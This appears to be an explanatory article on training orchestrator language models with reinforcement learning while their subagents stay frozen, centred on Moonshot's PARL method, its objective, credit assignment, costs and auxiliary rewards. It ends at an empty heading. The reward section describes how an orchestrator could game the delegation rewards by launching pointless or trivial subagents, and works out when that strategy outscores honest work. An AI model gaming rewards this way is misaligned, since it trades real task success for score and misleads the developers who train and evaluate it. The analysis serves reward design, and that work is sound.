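# Reinforcement Learning of Orchestrator Agents That Delegate to Frozen Subagents

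## Orchestrators, subagents and the choice to train only one of them

An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task, assigns the parts to other language-model instances, called subagents, and combines their results. Developers can train these models with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model according to how well its attempts score. One version of that training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen, meaning that training doesn't change their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. The best-documented case is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in January 2026 with its model Kimi K2.5.

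The argument for using a team of agents starts with the limits of a single agent. In the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team describes agents that take every step in sequence. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and on a large enough task they run out of tool calls or room to reason before they finish.

### One task, followed through

Suppose a user wants to know last year's revenue, the number of employees and the chief executive's name for each of 12 companies, which makes 36 facts.

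A lone agent would look up the companies one after another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes the loop such an agent runs. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and then an action, which is either a tool call or the signal to finish. The result of a tool call is added to the agent's context, the text it can read when it writes its next turn. By the time the agent reaches the ninth company, its context also holds search results and half-relevant web pages about the first eight.

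An orchestrator can also delegate. Moonshot gave K2.5 tools for creating subagents and assigning tasks to them, so it delegates by making tool calls. For the 12 companies, the orchestrator might create 12 subagents and write each one a brief telling it to find the three facts about its company, prefer the company's own filings, stop after 15 searches, and return every figure with its year and source. A brief contains the instruction, any background the subagent needs, the tools it may use, and sometimes a budget.

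Each subagent starts with little besides its brief. It cannot see the user's request unless the orchestrator copied it in, or the work of the other 11 subagents, which run at the same time. For example, a subagent might find two revenue figures, because the company's financial year ends in March, and pick one. It then returns a report of perhaps four lines, while the pages it read and the figure it rejected stay in its own context. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page from the K2.6 period, calls this arrangement context sharding and compares each subagent's context to a private notebook from which only the key conclusions reach the orchestrator.

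The 12 reports then arrive in the orchestrator's context as text. Eleven are complete and one lacks the number of employees. The orchestrator can send a second brief, run the search itself or leave the cell blank, and then it builds the table. It cannot directly see how any subagent arrived at a figure, so a wrong revenue number with a respectable-looking source will probably end up in the answer.

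*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train teams of language models, divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. All five occur in the company example, where deciding when to stop means choosing whether to accept a blank cell or keep looking. Zhang found no explicit reinforcement learning method for the decision to stop among the 84 works collected as of 4 May 2026.

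Moonshot's own demonstrations follow the same pattern at a larger scale. In one, described in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, a user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 niche YouTube domains. The orchestrator first researches and defines the domains, which it must do before it can write the subagents' briefs. It then creates 100 subagents that search in parallel.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

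A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A search query, a brief and the command that creates a subagent all consist of tokens, so changing the token probabilities also changes how often the model delegates and what it writes when it does.

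Training needs a set of tasks whose results a person or program can score. For each task, the policy makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it samples tokens at random. An orchestrator's rollout also includes everything its subagents do. The outcome reward is the score for the final result, regardless of the steps that led to it.

Suppose the orchestrator makes four rollouts on the company task, and the reward is the number of correct facts out of 36.

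| Rollout | What the orchestrator did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One subagent per company, precise briefs | 33 | +7.5 |
| 2 | Worked alone and ran out of steps | 18 | −7.5 |
| 3 | Three subagents with four companies each | 30 | +4.5 |
| 4 | One subagent per company, briefs that omit the year | 21 | −4.5 |

A raw score says little, since some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. The useful quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the comparable ones. In its simplest form it is the reward minus the group's average:

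A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group, so the average above is 25.5. Many implementations also divide by the spread of the rewards. The training step then adjusts the weights so as to increase the sum

Σ A_i · log π(y_i | x)

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the tokens y_i that it wrote in rollout i on task x. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely next time and a negative one makes them less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method that works by such comparisons. In *s³* (2026), a paper on training swarms of agents, each GRPO group consists of rollouts on one problem by one version of the policy, which keeps the comparison fair.

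This procedure doesn't identify which parts of rollout 1 were good. It gives the same push to every token the orchestrator wrote in it, including any clumsy brief for the seventh company. The method relies on repetition. Over thousands of tasks, habits that usually accompany high scores become more common, while the effects of chance associations tend to cancel out. When the subagents are frozen, y_i covers only the orchestrator's tokens, and a subagent's report is treated like a search result, as text the orchestrator read.

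### Prompting, training the lead, training everyone

The simplest way to build a team of agents is to use existing models without further training. A developer writes one prompt for a manager, others for a researcher or a checker, and a program that passes text between them. Moonshot AI's swarm grew out of this kind of work. By the company's account, a member of its staff tried in June 2025 to have Kimi collect stock-market information every day, and at the hundredth line of if-else code she realised that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand. Moonshot acknowledges that teams built from prompts and assigned roles are effective, but says they fit particular model versions and need frequent manual repair when the model or the environment changes. The company is promoting an alternative, but its criticism is credible, because a workflow tuned to one model's behaviour cannot adapt itself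 to the next model's.

Training only the orchestrator replaces hand-written rules for splitting and assigning work with learned ones. The developer still supplies the tools, tasks and scoring, but the orchestrator uses the scores of its own rollouts to learn whether to split a task and into what subtasks. The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator because it expected that updating the orchestrator and subagents together would make credit assignment unclear and training unstable.

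Co-training updates every role together despite those difficulties. A subagent can then learn to interpret terse briefs or write more useful reports, whereas an orchestrator with frozen subagents has to find wording that they already handle well. *s³* is a recent example of co-training in which agents share one team reward and send each other direct or broadcast messages. The training logs for one of its two kinds of task cover about 155,000 teams and 1.07 million messages. In the literature Zhang collected, methods that assign credit to individual agents or roles have received the most attention, and few methods yet assign it to the orchestrator.

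A developer who freezes the subagents must also choose which model to freeze. It can be an earlier checkpoint of the orchestrator, which is a copy of the model's weights saved during training that can be run as a separate model. It can also be a different model, perhaps smaller and cheaper, or from another company. Moonshot drew on both ideas. Its subagents came from fixed intermediate checkpoints, and its orchestrator was trained first with small subagents and later with larger ones.

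The choice of subagent affects what the orchestrator has to learn. An earlier copy of the orchestrator starts with much the same knowledge and gaps, so it can probably follow any brief that the orchestrator could, but the orchestrator may miss its mistakes. Neither assumption is safe with an unrelated model, and the orchestrator has to learn by trial what its subagents can do. Even a frozen copy becomes less similar to the orchestrator as training changes the orchestrator.

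The subagents' weights are frozen during training, but not necessarily in the product. Moonshot released a single post-trained K2.5 checkpoint and says that a single model powers its current swarm, so customers may well be using the updated weights for both the orchestrator and the subagents.

### From research systems to Kimi K3

Orchestrator-only training is slightly older than Moonshot's swarm. Two research systems from 2025, Puppeteer and AgentFlow, each trained a coordinating model and kept the models under it fixed. Moonshot applied the idea to K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters that it released on 27 January 2026. It described the training method, which it named Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), in a technical report the following month. Zhang calls it the clearest public example of trained orchestration in his collection.

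Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April 2026 with higher limits. Zhang gives up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. He takes these figures from Moonshot and treats them as a reported range of deployment that nobody outside the company has reproduced. They are limits on what the product will run and don't show how many subagents the orchestrator could use in training. On its K2.6 help page, Moonshot credits the PARL training method with extending the model from single tasks to collaborative work.

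Less is publicly known about Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot launched in July 2026. Moonshot AI's current help page, *Agent Swarm*, names K3 as the model behind the swarm, keeps the limit of 300 subagents and still presents PARL as the training method, in which the orchestrator learns while the subagents stay frozen. However, much of this text appears to be older than K3. The page illustrates the benefit of a swarm with a single-agent score of 15.9% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a BrowseComp score above 90% for K3. Even allowing for different test conditions, the 15.9% almost certainly belongs to an earlier model, and the description of the training may too.

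Moonshot's other K3 texts do little to explain how K3 learned to direct subagents. The launch post mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents running at once, but does not describe the training behind it. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, mentions neither Agent Swarm nor PARL. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains but does not mention swarms. There is one indirect clue in Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent reimplementation that follows the technical report. Its list of post-training components includes nine expert models and a method for distilling several teacher models into one, but no orchestrator training. Rots did not have to cover everything in the report, so the omission is weak evidence. Moonshot may have run PARL on K3 itself or carried the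 skill over from an earlier model by some other means, and the help page is compatible with either.

Moonshot offers the swarm in beta to members on four of its plans, and warns that a swarm task uses significantly more credits than an ordinary agent task.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell systems in which several agents work in parallel, and both have published more about how these systems work than about how the models learned to run them. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for parallel software-engineering agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has built-in subagents and lets users define their own, and the company has published an account of 16 Claude instances that together built a C compiler. Zhang reviewed this material with a cut-off of 4 May 2026 and found no disclosure of whether either company had used reinforcement learning to train coordination between agents.

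Given that silence, the lead model may have been trained heavily or not at all. A model creates subagents through its harness, the software that supplies its tools and carries out its calls, and a harness can run models that its maker never trained. For example, Moonshot ran K3 inside Claude Code for some of its published benchmarks. When a product launches 16 agents, this shows that the harness allows it, but very little about what the lead model learned.

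## What is updated when the subagents are frozen

PARL updates only the orchestrator, but each training step runs the whole team, and the frozen subagents generate most of the text.

### One training step

In the third rollout of the company example, the orchestrator gave four companies to each of three subagents and got 30 of the 36 facts right. It began by reading the user's request and sampling tokens, some of which were reasoning and others tool calls. In an appendix to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot lists the two delegation tools it used in its evaluations. create_subagent takes a name and a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets out the subagent's role. assign_task takes the name of a subagent and a task for it. With these tools, the orchestrator writes each brief in two parts, the system prompt and the task, and training can change the wording of either.

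When the orchestrator assigns a task, the training system starts a subagent, which is a separate run of a frozen intermediate checkpoint. The subagent does the task, and its report enters the orchestrator's context as an observation, the usual reinforcement learning term for what a policy receives from its environment after it acts. The orchestrator reads the three reports, may assign another task, and then writes the table.

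The training program then scores the rollout and updates the orchestrator according to the rollout's advantage. The reward depends mainly on the outcome, but also includes two auxiliary rewards that Moonshot phases out during training. At the next step, the updated orchestrator delegates to the same subagents.

Suppose the orchestrator writes 900 tokens in this rollout and each of the three subagents writes 20,000. Training then acts on only the orchestrator's 900 tokens, about 1.5% of the 60,900 generated. These token counts are invented, but Moonshot's BrowseComp evaluation had a similar imbalance in its step limits, with at most 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each subagent.

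The other 60,000 tokens still affect what the orchestrator learns. Its later tokens depend on the reports it has read, so it can learn to question a figure that has no source, or to send a second subagent to fill in a blank cell. The subagents learn nothing from the episode, even if one of them wrote the report that made the answer correct.

### Why the subagents' tokens drop out

Leaving out 98.5% of the text may look like a crude saving, but with frozen subagents it is mathematically exact. Let a_t be what the orchestrator writes at turn t, h_t everything in its context before that, and o_t what comes back, whether a search result or a report. The probability of the whole rollout is

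P = Π_t π_θ(a_t | h_t) · Π_t p(o_t | h_t, a_t)

where θ stands for the orchestrator's weights. The first product covers the orchestrator's choices and the second covers the responses of everything else. Policy-gradient training needs to know how log P changes as θ changes. The second product doesn't contain θ, because neither the web nor the subagents use those weights, and so it disappears:

∇ log P = Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

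Programmers implement this with a mask, a list that marks which tokens count towards the update. If the subagents ran the orchestrator's current weights, the second product would also depend on θ, and masking out their tokens would omit part of the gradient.

Freezing the subagents therefore turns a multi-agent problem into a single-agent one with an unusually complicated environment. *E³-Orch* (2026) also updates only the orchestrator and treats its frozen executors as part of the execution environment.

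### The policy objective

Moonshot gives one objective for its reinforcement learning in general and builds PARL on it. With i numbering the rollouts on a task, as before, and t now numbering the tokens within a rollout, it reads

L(θ) = E_x [ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t ( clip(ρ_it, α, β) · (r_i − r̄) − τ · (log ρ_it)² ) ]

ρ_it = π_θ(y_it | context) / π_old(y_it | context)

E_x is the average over training tasks, and π_old is the version of the policy that produced the rollouts. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under π_old. If the weights haven't changed since the rollouts, ρ is 1, and the first term gives each token the same gradient as the simpler sum in the company example, apart from the scaling by N. Since Moonshot excludes the subagents' work from the objective, the tokens y_it in a swarm rollout must be the orchestrator's.

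The term r_i − r̄ is the advantage in its simplest form. Moonshot doesn't divide it by the standard deviation, the usual measure of the rewards' spread, and this affects how much each task contributes to training. In the company example the best rollout had an advantage of 7.5. On another task the rewards might be 26, 25, 26 and 25, and the best rollouts would have an advantage of 0.5. Moonshot's formula gives the best rollout in the company example 15 times as much weight as these. After division by the standard deviation the advantages would be about 1.2 and 1, so a near-tie would count almost as much as a clear difference. Giving near-ties less weight seems sensible for an orchestrator whose scores depend partly on its subagents' luck.

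N is the total number of tokens in the group's rollouts. Every token gets the same weight, so a rollout in which the orchestrator wrote 1,800 tokens affects the update about twice as much as a 900-token rollout with the same advantage.

The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, and the weights also change during training. As π_θ drifts further from π_old, the old rollouts become less informative about the policy being trained. Moonshot's clip addresses this by setting a permitted range for log ρ and giving no policy gradient to tokens whose log ρ falls outside it.

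Suppose the allowed range for the log-ratio is −0.3 to 0.3, and a token's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. The log-ratio is −0.41, so the token is excluded from this update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which this kind of clipping comes, would keep the token's gradient if its advantage were positive, because that gradient would bring the probability back up. Moonshot excludes the token whatever the sign of its advantage. It reports that the mechanism was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

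Moonshot's notation is inconsistent, since the formula clips the ratio but the explanation puts the limits on its logarithm. Both limits are also supposed to be positive. Taken literally, the explanation would exclude every token whose probability had not changed, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The intended range must extend both above and below the value for an unchanged probability.

The last term, τ · (log ρ)², penalizes moving away from the old policy. Doubling a token's probability incurs the same penalty as halving it, because log 2 and log ½ differ only in sign. The penalty grows with the square of the log-ratio, so a token with a log-ratio of 0.4 incurs 16 times the penalty of one at 0.1. As the formula is written, the penalty is outside the clip, so it would still push a token's probability back toward the old policy when clipping has removed the reward's effect on that token.

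The objective would look the same for a single agent with a search engine as it does for a swarm. This is part of the appeal of freezing the subagents, because Moonshot could reuse an algorithm it already had.

### Credit and stability

The third rollout shows the credit problem that Moonshot wanted to avoid. Suppose two subagents found all 12 of their facts and the third found only 6. The rollout did better than its group's average, with an advantage of +4.5. If training gave that advantage to every agent, it would reinforce the third subagent's careless searching along with the good work of the others. In a rollout that scored badly, the same method would penalize a subagent that had done everything right. Moonshot argues more generally that whether the final answer is correct doesn't establish how well each subagent performed.

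Freezing the subagents removes the credit assignment problem for them, since they receive no updates. The orchestrator still has a version of the problem because all 900 of its tokens share one score. That score also penalizes the orchestrator for subagent failures that no brief would have prevented.

How much this matters depends on how reliable the subagents are. Suppose a task counts as solved only if three subtasks all succeed, and each succeeds independently 70% of the time. The same plan then succeeds 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time and fails the other 66%, even though the orchestrator does nothing differently. A worse plan, whose vaguer briefs reduce each subtask's success rate to 50%, succeeds 12.5% of the time. If each plan gets one rollout, the better plan scores higher 30% of the time, the worse plan scores higher 8% of the time, and they tie the remaining 62%. The reward favors the better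 plan on average, but training needs many rollouts to detect the difference. Partial credit, such as a point for each correct fact, would help a good deal.

One benefit of freezing the subagents is stability. In co-training, the subagents change while the orchestrator is learning to use them. The orchestrator may learn that they need a reminder to check the financial year, but a hundred steps later the reminder may be unnecessary or have a different effect. Because their weights are fixed, frozen subagents respond to a given brief with the same distribution of reports throughout training, provided that the tools and web pages behave the same.

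*Kimi K2.5* describes the feedback from subagents as "non-stationary" even though the subagents are frozen, probably using the word loosely to mean noisy. In reinforcement learning, the word normally means that the odds of each outcome change over time for the same action in the same situation. A die roll is unpredictable but stationary, because its odds stay the same. Moonshot doesn't explain its usage, though several features of PARL could justify it. The company replaces small subagents with larger ones during training, which changes the odds abruptly. It also phases out the auxiliary rewards, so an identical rollout can earn a different score later on. And as the orchestrator changes, it sends its subagents different briefs, which alters the mix of reports even though the response to any one brief stays the same. However, Moonshot attributes the problem to "independent subagent execution",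 and none of these explanations fits that phrase well.

It is harder to judge how unstable co-training would have been. Zhang cites Dr. MAS, in which plain GRPO became unstable with several agents and normalising each agent's advantages separately fixed the problem. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) successfully trained one 4-billion-parameter model to act as both lead agent and subagents, giving every agent in a rollout the same advantage. As precautions, they averaged the update over the agents in each rollout so that a rollout with many subagents could not dominate, and they prevented subagents from creating their own subagents because this had severely destabilised training.

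So co-training is possible with a small model and up to ten subagents per turn. It is unknown whether it would have been possible with a trillion-parameter model and far larger teams, and Zhang gives a reason for caution. A single final score becomes a weaker guide to each decision as the number of decisions grows, and most academic methods train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, well below K2.5's limit of 1,500.

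### What a fixed subagent costs the team

The main drawback of freezing the subagents is that their skill limits the team. Zhang notes that training only the orchestrator takes little compute but cannot change the subagents' abilities. If a subagent consistently misreads consolidated accounts, training the orchestrator will not teach it to read them.

The limit is higher than a subagent's average performance, though, because the orchestrator can learn to use the subagent better. In the earlier example of three subtasks with a 70% success rate, the orchestrator might learn to give every subtask to two subagents. If the two fail independently and the orchestrator can recognise a correct report, each subtask succeeds 91% of the time and the whole task 75% of the time, up from 34%. Training the subagents until each succeeded 90% of the time would achieve about the same (73%) without doubling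 the work. Both assumptions are also generous. Two runs of one frozen model tend to share their mistakes, so a subagent that misreads accounts will probably give the same wrong number the second time.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how much subagent skill matters. After training their model in both roles, they tested every combination of trained and untrained models on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks whose answers are tables. Item F1, which measures how accurately and completely the team fills individual cells, was 31.2% with the untrained model in both roles and 40.0% with the trained model in both. Upgrading only the lead agent or only the subagents produced similar gains on that measure. On row F1, where an entire row has to be right, trained subagents helped more than a trained lead.

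That result suggests that training only the orchestrator may leave much unimproved, but it doesn't test this directly. The lead was trained alongside subagents that were also improving, then paired with untrained ones. A lead trained with frozen subagents from the start would have adapted to their weaknesses and might have done better.

The same paper shows why the orchestrator needs training. When Xu and colleagues used the untrained model as both orchestrator and subagent and increased the number of subagents to ten, the results got worse. They suspect that conflicting reports overwhelmed the orchestrator. The trained team kept improving as they added subagents, up to ten.

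A second drawback of freezing the subagents is that it wastes experience. The three subagents in the company example produced 60,000 tokens of searching, some good and some bad, and under PARL these tokens only help the orchestrator learn what subagents tend to do. Co-training could train the subagents on them directly, if there were a way to tell the good searching from the bad.

### Frozen and co-trained teams compared

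In Section 3 of *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot argues for freezing the subagents. An ablation, an experiment that changes one design choice and keeps the rest the same, could settle the argument, but there isn't one in that section, the later sections or the appendices. Moonshot compares the swarm with a single agent and with another way of managing a long context. It also shows that accuracy rose smoothly during PARL training. That is encouraging for PARL, but without the same curve for a co-trained team, it is little evidence of whether freezing was responsible.

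*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison so far. The researchers started from one checkpoint of Ling-3-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, that had already been trained on example transcripts. They then trained it in three ways with the same data, harness and execution budget, and tested all the versions on BrowseComp. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each subagent's report had helped or harmed the research.

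| Further training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both roles, everyone shares the team's credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both roles, credit depends on report quality | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

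Critical steps are the steps on the longest path through a parallel run, so a lower number means less waiting.

Orchestrator-only training scored lowest, below the model it started from, but the differences in accuracy are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the 0.6-point gap between frozen subagents and simple co-training is too small to mean much. The 3.1-point gap between frozen subagents and the last row is larger but still less than two standard errors of the difference, if the runs are independent. Wu and colleagues also proposed the method in the last row, so they had good reason to tune it well.

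The report ratings are more informative. With frozen subagents, the share of helpful reports barely moved, from 27.11% to 27.42%. That is what one would expect if better briefs were the only route to better reports. When both roles trained on shared credit, helpful reports fell to 21.15% and harmful ones increased. Training the subagents on the team's score apparently made them worse at their jobs, which is the failure Moonshot predicted. When a judgement of each report decided whether its author could receive praise or blame, the subagents improved. (The judge's labels served in training for that last version, so its high rating is partly built in. This doesn't affect the other rows.)

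On this evidence, Moonshot was right about the danger of simple co-training, and freezing the subagents was a reasonable way to avoid it. Freezing looks less attractive when a developer has a workable way to give subagents their own credit. Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and used none of Moonshot's auxiliary rewards, so their experiment doesn't test PARL itself. They also object that freezing creates a mismatch if the updated model later serves as both orchestrator and subagent.

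An earlier comparison in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points in the same direction. The paper reports that separate models for the main agent and the subagent, both trained with a method called M-GRPO, consistently beat a version with frozen subagents on three benchmarks, including GAIA, a test for general assistants. This comparison is less even, because the trained subagent's reward included a language model's assessment of how well it had carried out each subtask, which the frozen version could not use. The two results are also not fully independent, because both research teams have members at Ant Group.

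The work of Hong and colleagues also shows the complications Moonshot avoided by freezing its subagents. The main agent might call its subagent twice in one rollout and 11 times in another, so the size of training batches is unpredictable. Hong and colleagues duplicate or discard subagent runs at random until every rollout has eight. The two models train on separate servers and exchange rewards through a shared database. According to Zhang, MATPO, a third co-training method, trains a single model as both planner and worker, with a separate advantage for each role.

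### Paying for the rollouts

Zhang estimates the cost of a rollout with K subagents as

C ≈ Σ_k (L_k · c_tok + T_k · c_tool) + C_orch

where subagent k processes L_k tokens and makes T_k tool calls, the two c's are the costs of one token and one call, and C_orch is the orchestrator's own cost. The sum covers work that PARL never trains on. In the example, a group of eight rollouts on one task would generate 487,200 tokens so that the orchestrator could learn from 7,200.

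Zhang roughly estimates that a rollout at the limits of the K2.6 swarm would cost ten to several thousand times as much as a short piece of reasoning by one agent. Training then multiplies that cost by the group size.

Freezing the subagents means the developer doesn't have to compute updates for their tokens, but still has to generate those tokens. When Xu and colleagues profiled their co-training, rollouts took nearly 90% of each step's time, so skipping the subagents' updates could have saved at most about a tenth of it. Training their 4-billion-parameter model took about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours, which helps explain why careful comparisons at larger sizes are rare.

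A larger saving comes from being able to use smaller subagents. Moonshot says it started with small ones for efficiency. If a small model needed a tenth as much compute per token, the 60,000 subagent tokens in the example would take as much compute as 6,000 tokens from the larger model. Moonshot hasn't published the sizes it used or when it switched to larger ones.

Small subagents also fail more often, which reduces the saving. If three subtasks each succeed half the time and the task needs all of them, a group of four rollouts will contain no successes 59% of the time. Without an auxiliary reward, all four rewards are then equal, every advantage is zero, and the orchestrator learns nothing from the group. The orchestrator may also pick up habits that suit weak subagents, such as splitting tasks too finely or checking everything twice, and have to unlearn them after the switch to larger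 ones. Starting with small subagents is probably most useful for basic skills like writing a valid brief and waiting for the answer.

The orchestrator and its subagents use different weights, so they need separate inference instances, which are copies of a model in memory. The right ratio of orchestrator to subagent instances changes during training. If the orchestrator does everything itself, the subagents' machines sit idle. In the company example, the subagents generate 98.5% of the tokens and need most of the hardware. Moonshot found that parallelism increased gradually during training, and its software can adjust the ratio as this happens.

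A group of subagents takes as long as its slowest member, and in a simple design the whole training step has to wait for that subagent. Zhang describes several systems that reduce this delay. MarsRL runs different stages of different rollouts at the same time, and Agent Lightning collects rollouts in a buffer so that training can continue while agents are still working. Moonshot's system runs each agent task independently, lets a task start further tasks, and can manage up to 100,000 of them at once. It also supports partial rollouts, in which a long attempt stops at the end of one training step and resumes in a later one. The orchestrator may then finish a rollout with newer weights than it started with, so the early tokens come from an outdated policy. This increases the drift that the clip and the penalty have to limit.

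## Rewards that teach a model to delegate

An orchestrator trained only on an outcome reward can learn to stop delegating. At the start of training, it can already search, read and calculate by itself, but it has had little practice writing briefs, and a small frozen subagent often fails even with a good one. Solo rollouts therefore tend to score higher than delegating rollouts. The delegating rollouts get negative advantages, so each update makes delegation a little less likely.

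The decline can then become hard to reverse. Training compares rollouts on the same task, so a group in which no rollout delegates provides no information about whether delegation helps. If the orchestrator delegates in 10% of its rollouts, 43% of groups of eight contain no delegation. If it delegates in 1%, 92% of groups contain none. By that stage, training would rarely reinforce delegation, even if the developer had switched to much better subagents that made it worthwhile.

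Moonshot calls this failure serial collapse. *Kimi K2.5* describes it as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. The launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, calls it a common failure mode. Neither text shows a training run that collapsed, so it is unclear how often collapse happens or how quickly it sets in.

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*. They trained ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that delegates to three larger frozen models. When they began reinforcement learning directly from the base model, it stopped using tools and went back to answering in a single turn. They explain that the untrained model rarely wrote valid calls, so most rollouts ended in errors and avoiding tools became the safe choice. Serial collapse is less extreme, since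 the orchestrator still uses its own search tools, but in both cases training suppresses an action before the model has learned to do it well.

Yuan and colleagues solved the problem by first fine-tuning the model on 4,470 successful orchestration runs, giving priority to runs that had recovered from a tool failure. Wu and colleagues' orchestrator also learned from examples first, and it still delegated after training on the outcome reward alone. A model that has already seen examples of good delegation may therefore not need extra rewards to prevent serial collapse. Moonshot doesn't say whether K2.5 had seen any before PARL began.

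### The PARL reward

Moonshot's solution is to add two auxiliary rewards to the outcome reward:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here x is the task and y is the solution. The last term, r_perf, is the outcome reward. In its reinforcement learning more generally, Moonshot scores tasks with checkable answers by rule. It scores open-ended tasks with generative reward models, which are language models that grade the output.

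The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, which is meant to prevent serial collapse. A rollout that delegates can receive some reward even when its answer is wrong, so it may score higher than a solo rollout that also failed. This keeps the orchestrator trying delegation long enough to get better at it.

This term would be easy to exploit on its own. The orchestrator could collect the reward by starting dozens of subagents with meaningless tasks, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the orchestrator when subagents complete their subtasks.

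The weights λ1 and λ2 scale the two auxiliary rewards. Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so that the final policy is optimised for the task itself.

Neither the K2.5 technical report nor the launch post gives a formula for r_parallel or r_finish. If r_parallel counts subagents without a ceiling, the hundredth subagent adds as much reward as the first. If it only checks whether the orchestrator created any, a second subagent adds no reward. The definition of r_finish is also ambiguous. Moonshot calls it the "sub-agent finish rate", which could include every subagent that stops and returns a report, but also says that it concerns successful completion, which would require someone or something to judge each report.

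Moonshot hasn't published the starting values of λ1 and λ2 either, or when and how fast they fall. Zhang notes this omission and found no principled way to set the schedule in the literature he collected, where developers tune such weights by hand. He suggests tying the schedule to a measured sign of convergence instead of the number of training steps.

Zhang also describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over working serially. That would be safer than a reward for creating subagents, because useless subagents don't speed anything up. However, Moonshot calls r_parallel an "instantiation reward" and mentions creating subagents but not saving time in its explanation, so r_parallel more likely rewards creating them.

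### An example with invented weights

The table uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. In this example, λ1 and λ2 are both 0.2, and each auxiliary term ranges from 0 to 1. The term r_parallel is 1 for any rollout with 12 subagents, r_finish is the share of subagents that complete their subtasks, and r_perf is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward early in training | Reward once λ1 = λ2 = 0 |
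|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 subagents, none finish, answer wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 12 useful subtasks, 9 finish, answer wrong | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 12 trivial subtasks, all finish, answer wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Works alone and succeeds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 useful subtasks, all finish, answer correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |

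The auxiliary rewards have the most effect on tasks that the orchestrator cannot yet solve. For example, a group might contain four failed rollouts, three in which the orchestrator worked alone and one in which it delegated 12 useful subtasks. With the outcome reward alone, all four score 0 and the orchestrator learns nothing from them. The auxiliary rewards give the delegating rollout an advantage of about +0.26 and each of the others about −0.09, which makes delegation more likely.

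The finish term also partly works. A rollout that starts 12 subagents and lets them all run out of steps gets 0.20, half of what it would get if they had finished. But a subagent asked to repeat the name of a company will finish every time. The rollout with trivial subtasks scores 0.40, more than the honest attempt at 0.35, because hard subtasks are less likely to finish than easy ones. Moonshot says that r_finish guides the policy towards "valid and effective decompositions", but finishing a subtask shows only that it was feasible, not that it contributed anything to the answer.

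Only r_perf can make that distinction, and early in training it competes with the other two terms. With these weights, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but training reinforces strategies according to their average reward over many rollouts. If the orchestrator solves a task 60% of the time alone and 30% of the time when it wastes effort on trivial subtasks, the solo strategy averages 0.60 and the wasteful one averages 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, so training would favour the strategy that fails more often.

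Reducing the weights so that λ1 + λ2 falls below 0.30 makes the wasteful strategy earn less than working alone, and at zero it earns exactly half as much. A developer could start with smaller weights, but they would be less effective against serial collapse.

However, removing the reward for useless subagents does not penalise them. If one rollout solves a task with 12 useful subagents and another solves it with the same 12 plus 20 pointless ones, both now score 1. Neither has an advantage over the other, so training does not discourage an orchestrator that already launches pointless subagents from continuing to do so. The habit would fade only if it did some harm, for instance by filling the orchestrator's context with irrelevant reports.

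When the weights fall also matters. If they fall before the orchestrator can delegate well, serial collapse may return, and if they stay high for too long, the orchestrator has more time to learn wasteful habits. Zhang treats such rewards as temporary scaffolds that help early exploration but do harm at convergence, and considers PARL the clearest acknowledgement of this in his collection. Moonshot's published training curve shows parallelism rising, but useful and wasteful delegation would both increase it.

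### Critical steps

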